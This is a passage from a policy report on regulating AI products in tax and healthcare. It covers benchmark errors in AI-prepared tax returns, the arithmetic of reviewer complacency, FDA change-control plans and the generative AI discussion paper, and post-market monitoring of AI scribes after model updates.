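The last row uses ordinary debugging, in which the model revises its program after seeing the results of test returns. Han and colleagues' own method, which traces each mistake to a box on the form, also took GPT-6 to 100% but helped Claude Opus 5.5 less.

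The same model can therefore be unreliable or perfect on this test, depending on how the developer uses it. This supports HMRC's decision to make Self Assessment software use HMRC's own calculator. Taxpayers could hardly be expected to catch the errors themselves, because a tax form can contain chains of up to 30 dependent steps, and GPT-5.5, an earlier model, made more mistakes on longer chains.

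Expert checks can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude's calculations with those of the reference program, and seven differed. Claude was wrong in six of them. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers a limit of $400,000 when the official instructions specified $200,000.

The benchmark supplies all the facts about the taxpayer, so it does not test whether a chatbot might misunderstand a remark or misclassify a purchase at an earlier stage. The results are also based on American tax, so developers of British products would need to run their own tests.

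No published study appears to have measured how often ordinary taxpayers notice mistakes in AI-prepared returns. Whether they do probably depends on the type of mistake. A sole trader knows whether she bought a van, so she may spot an invented purchase if the product shows her a list of expenses. She is much less likely to notice that the product has claimed the full cost of a van she also uses privately, because she would need some knowledge of tax to recognise the error.

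Research on other tasks suggests that users may miss many of these errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people accepted a language model's right answers about 71% to 81% of the time but rejected its wrong ones only about 25% to 54% of the time, depending on answer length. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output.

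HMRC could test fairly cheaply whether the reminder in its guidance does any good. It could give a few hundred sole traders draft returns with planted mistakes, show some a general reminder to check and others a specific question such as "Did you buy this van?", and compare how many mistakes each group found.

### If reviewers relax as drafts improve

A simple calculation shows how the quality of drafts and the quality of review combine. If a share *e* of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of final documents with a serious error is:

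e × (1 − c)

Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of those errors. Then 1.5% of the final documents still contain one. The 5% is close to the rate in the Davis pilot, but the 70% is an assumption. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Drafts with a serious error | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that remain per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 15 |
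| 2% | 70% | 6 |
| 2% | 40% | 12 |
| 2% | 25% | 15 |
| 2% | 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 |

If a developer reduces the error rate from 5% to 2% and reviewers stay as careful as before, the number of errors they miss falls from 15 to 6. If reviewers start to skim because they see fewer mistakes, and catch only 25% of errors, they miss 15 again. If they catch only 10%, they miss 18, and patients or taxpayers are worse off than with the less accurate product.

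This effect has a limit. Once fewer than 1.5% of drafts contain a serious error, the final documents will be better than they were at the start even if nobody reads the drafts. A good enough product can therefore make up for careless reviewers, but its developer would have to show the low error rate through testing, because the reviewers would no longer be finding the errors.

The type of error also matters. Suppose the original 50 errors per 1,000 drafts are half inventions and half omissions, and reviewers catch 90% of the inventions but only 50% of the omissions. The overall catch rate is still 70%, and 15 errors still get through, 12.5 of them omissions. Halving the inventions would reduce the total only to about 14, while halving the omissions would reduce it to about 9. A developer that concentrates on hallucinations because customers complain about them may be working on errors reviewers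 would have caught anyway.

Hospitals can look for signs that clinicians are checking notes less carefully. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that clinicians leave unedited or edit heavily. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the scribe has improved or that clinicians have stopped reading carefully, so a hospital would also need to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings.

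## What happens when the model changes after approval?

A certificate covers the version of a product that was examined. The developer can later add a feature, rewrite the model's instructions or change the documents the product looks up. The foundation model's supplier can also change the model, and the developer may have no say.

Suppose a certified AI scribe leaves out the patient's allergy in one of every 1,000 notes that should mention it. The model supplier then releases an update that shortens the summaries. Most users like the change, but the scribe now leaves out the allergy in three of every 1,000 such notes. Its label, website and certificate have not changed.

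The consultancy Innolitics advises developers to negotiate with the supplier for advance notice of changes and for version pinning, which keeps a product on a named version of the model. Pinning only delays a model change, because suppliers eventually retire old models. A small developer may struggle to get either term.

A product can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example when a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that American quality rules require a manufacturer to re-verify a released device when its design changes. A gradual decline involves no design change, so it would not trigger this check.

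### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA's main answer to planned changes is the predetermined change control plan, which works in five steps:

1. In its application, the developer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on more recordings.
2. For each change, it describes the tests it will run, the results the new version must achieve and the risks.
3. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
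4. After authorisation, the developer makes a listed change, runs the agreed tests and records the results. If the new version passes, the developer can release it without a new application.
5. If the new version fails, or the change is not on the list, the developer cannot use the plan to release it.

The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

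These plans are still fairly uncommon. The FDA authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, and 12 (14%) of the authorisations referred to a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The count shows how many devices have permission to update in this way, but not how many developers have used it or whether the updated versions work as well as the originals.

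A developer without a plan may have to apply again. The FDA has a shorter application, the Special 510(k), for some changes to a company's own device. Twelve companies used it successfully that quarter. Lunit, for example, changed the model in its mammography software, and Imeka extended its brain scan analysis to adolescents. The FDA took a median of 29 days to decide these applications, compared with 170.5 days for traditional 510(k)s. A month's wait may be acceptable for a yearly upgrade, but the shorter application is little help to a developer whose supplier has already changed the model.

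Eleven of the 12 authorisations that mentioned a plan went through the slower traditional route. The exception was DESKi's heart ultrasound software, whose plan the FDA had already cleared in an earlier traditional application. Innolitics concludes that a plan does not turn a substantial application into "lightweight maintenance".

Plans are easiest to write for products with a narrow task. One of the 12 devices, from TytoCare, analyses 6 to 12 seconds of lung sound and reports whether the patient is wheezing. Experts can label each test recording as a wheeze or not, so a developer can state in advance how often a retrained model must be right. Such a target is harder to set for a scribe product, because a consultation has no single correct summary. A scribe company also cannot describe next year's model if its supplier hasn't built it yet. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of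 GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says that developers may be unable to specify changes to generative products fully in advance, particularly updates to a foundation model.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

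According to MedTech Dive, a government spokesperson said the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's description of its insulin app, or with the two generative devices Lin and colleagues counted by 2023. The FDA may not count UpDoc's app because its language model does not calculate the dose.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving general information, directing someone to do something, acting under supervision and acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling a patient how to adjust insulin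 is high risk, even though the patient makes the adjustment. When the software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. An instruction would still be an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor", and a conversation that begins with general information may gradually turn into advice. If an updated model gave more specific instructions than the old one, it could therefore raise the product's risk without any change to the label.

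Covington notes that the paper does not explain how much evidence each risk level would require, or how the levels fit the existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if a small difference in risk category led to much heavier duties, companies would design products around the boundaries. They might have the same reason to describe an update as minor.

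### Assessing competence before sale

The paper takes its approach to testing from medical training. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so they test her knowledge and then watch her work. The software equivalent of the exam would be benchmarking, in which the developer runs the product through a large set of test cases. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, signals uncertainty and works equally well for different groups of patients. The developer would test the finished product, because the same foundation model can behave very differently in two products.

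The FDA would then expect some confirmation that the product works in clinical conditions. It suggests five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the developer runs the product on data from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment:** the product runs in a working clinic, but its output does not affect care.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
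- **Prospective study:** researchers plan a study and then follow patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

A developer could fairly cheaply repeat the first two methods whenever the model changed, but not a randomised trial. If a device needed a trial to reach the market, most later versions would therefore have to rely on weaker evidence than the original did.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it could imply that software has a general ability like a person's. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to refer them to a doctor. Such tests would also make updates easier to check, since a new model may be better at one task and worse at another, and a single competence score could hide the decline.

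### Testing the new version against the old

The test results from before the sale could serve as a baseline. After a change, the developer would repeat the tests and compare the scores. This would solve part of the problem with change control plans, because the developer would only have to specify how well the new model must perform, without predicting what it will be like.

Lenz points out that the paper does not discuss how developers should set the requirements from which they derive their pass marks. She argues that this question should come before the choice of tests. A developer could repeat a test perfectly and still have no good reason to accept one missing allergy in 1,000 notes but reject three.

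Old tests can also become too easy. The FDA warns that public benchmarks may be contaminated, meaning that a model's training data includes the test questions. A new foundation model might score higher than its predecessor because it was trained on the answers. Developers would need to keep some test cases private and replace them from time to time, but new cases make comparison with the original score less exact.

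Someone also has to notice that the model has changed. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. That depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the scribe's developer runs 1,000 test conversations a night, each mentioning an allergy, and investigates if four or more allergies are missing from the notes. On the night after the update, the test would have only about a 35% chance of triggering an investigation. With 10,000 conversations and a threshold of 20, the chance would be about 98%, with roughly one false alarm a year. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the developer finds every one.

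The FDA has not decided which changes would need its permission. The options it is considering range from recording the change in the company's own quality system to getting authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Files from foundation model suppliers

A device developer may know little about the model it uses, so the FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily send it confidential files about their models. A developer could then refer to a file in its application, with the supplier's permission, and the FDA could read the file without the developer or the public seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a drug application that relies on a confidential file from the maker of the gel capsule.

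A file could describe the model's training data, known failures, healthcare test results and safeguards. It could also include a commitment to announce updates, which would probably be the most useful part for a developer that has to test each update. If the FDA accepted a file, it would not be approving the model for medical use, and the developer would still have to prove its own product was safe.

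The FDA recognises that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics thinks a voluntary file could help a supplier attract device developers as customers. That is plausible for a supplier that wants to specialise in healthcare, but medical devices are probably a small part of the largest model companies' business. Some of the most widely used models may therefore have no file.

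### Less evidence before sale and more afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. The developer might repeat its benchmarks regularly, look for declining performance and ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real outputs.

Innolitics strongly supports exchanging studies before sale for monitoring afterwards. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted, and the company can pay for it from sales. Innolitics has argued for this since 2024 and has a commercial interest in the outcome. The argument is still good for models that change, because even an excellent study of last year's version may be little evidence of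 how the current one performs.

The product's first users would bear the extra uncertainty, and companies already recall some AI devices within a year of clearance. The exchange is therefore better suited to software whose errors are visible and reversible, such as a poorly worded exercise plan, than to an insulin app.

The exchange also depends on the monitoring taking place. Lenz thinks the proposed controls after sale may require new legal authority, while the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. Without that authority, the FDA could give up evidence before sale and be unable to enforce what the developer promised in return. Lenz adds that the FDA has said in earlier guidance on other devices that later data could fill gaps in early evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to allow this.

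The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), lets participating companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that the participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

TEMPO could produce evidence that a company would otherwise have to pay for before earning any revenue. But patients who improve during therapy might have improved without it, so the data will be hard to interpret unless there is a suitable comparison group. If a company also changed models halfway through, its results would combine data from two products, and the average might not be accurate for either.

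In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has recommended staged authorisation with continuous monitoring. When the MHRA published the recommendations on 10 September 2026, it said a cross-government response would follow separately. The government has accepted the recommendations but still has to put them into practice.

Staged authorisation has the same weakness as TEMPO if the model changes between stages. A scribe might qualify for wider use because of one model's good results, then run on a different model in thousands of clinics. Regulators could require the developer to repeat the tests at each stage, and could move a product back a stage if the new version did worse.

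### Updates under the other approaches

The other approaches have no certificate to go out of date, but their users face the same updates.

| Approach | Who has to deal with a model update | What they are supposed to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HMRC's expectations** | The developer | Control versions, test and keep monitoring | Nobody outside the company checks |
| **NHS contracts and registry** | The supplier and the hospital or GP practice | Supplier reports changes; buyer uses its contract to monitor and manage them | The supplier may not know about a change to the model |
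| **US device approval** | The developer | Follow an agreed plan, or decide whether the change needs a new application | Developers cannot describe many changes in advance |
| **UK financial conduct rules** | The financial firm | Keep checking customer outcomes | The firm may see harm before it learns of the update |

Version control, which HMRC has called for, would at least help a developer work out which returns a faulty version had prepared. It would help more if HMRC also received the version number, as Dodwell and colleagues suggested, because HMRC could then look for the same error in other returns.

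The contractual rights that NHS England wants boards to secure depend on the software company's contract with its own supplier. A scribe company can give a hospital 30 days' notice of an update only if its supplier also gives notice or lets it stay on the old version.

In finance, firms can try AI systems with real customers through live testing in the FCA's AI Lab. A bank might discover that customers misunderstand its mortgage chatbot in ways that staff playing customers did not. Taking part does not count as approval. A live test also shows only how the system performs at the time, so the bank would have to keep testing after the FCA's involvement ended.

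Continuous monitoring brings certification closer to principles-based supervision. A device developer would have to keep showing that its product worked, much as a bank has to keep checking its customers' outcomes. Live testing moves finance slightly toward certification by letting the regulator see some systems early.

The FDA could agree a minimum score with the developer before sale and treat a lower score as a reason to act, while the FCA's Consumer Duty sets no error rate. Device regulators place the main duty on the developer, whereas the FCA places it on the firm that uses the product. Good monitoring needs information from both developers and users, because a scribe company can count missing allergies in test conversations, but only the hospital can find out whether a patient later received the wrong drug.

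### Who would do the monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate generative AI medical devices, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over who should be responsible once a product is in use. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider those companies best equipped to evaluate the tools.

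The American Hospital Association (AHA) had taken a similar position in December 2025, in response to an earlier FDA request. It asked for monitoring standards aimed at developers and vendors, and for help with the infrastructure that monitoring requires. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, which represents device companies, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements". AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide strong mechanisms for surveillance.

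Each group would save money if another did the work, but the providers have the better argument about who should test the model, because a developer can run one set of tests for all its customers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening". Her university's medical centre examines AI tools closely, which a small clinic would find much harder to do.

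Regulators are unlikely to have enough staff to monitor AI products after sale themselves. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a Paragon Institute proposal, cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf as saying that the agency could not do this on its own. The proposal would concentrate inspections on devices whose consistency had given objective cause for concern. This would save effort, but someone would first have to collect the information that raised the concern. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI* describes another proposal, by Patel and Blumenthal, to create a body that could certify clinical generative AI and later withdraw the certificate.

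Other AI systems will probably do much of the routine checking. A person would need more than 300 hours to read 10,000 test notes at two minutes each, so nobody could do it every night. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help, and recognises that developers would have to evaluate these too.

A supervisor that is usually right may not be good enough for rare errors. Suppose it checks 10,000 notes a night and judges 95% of them correctly, and the scribe has omitted an allergy from 10 of them. The supervisor would flag about nine of those 10, along with roughly 500 correct notes. If the update tripled the number of errors to 30, the number of flagged notes would rise by only about 18, which is less than the typical variation from one night to the next if the false alarms are random. People would have to check the flagged notes to find the real errors, which would take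 about 17 hours a night at two minutes each.
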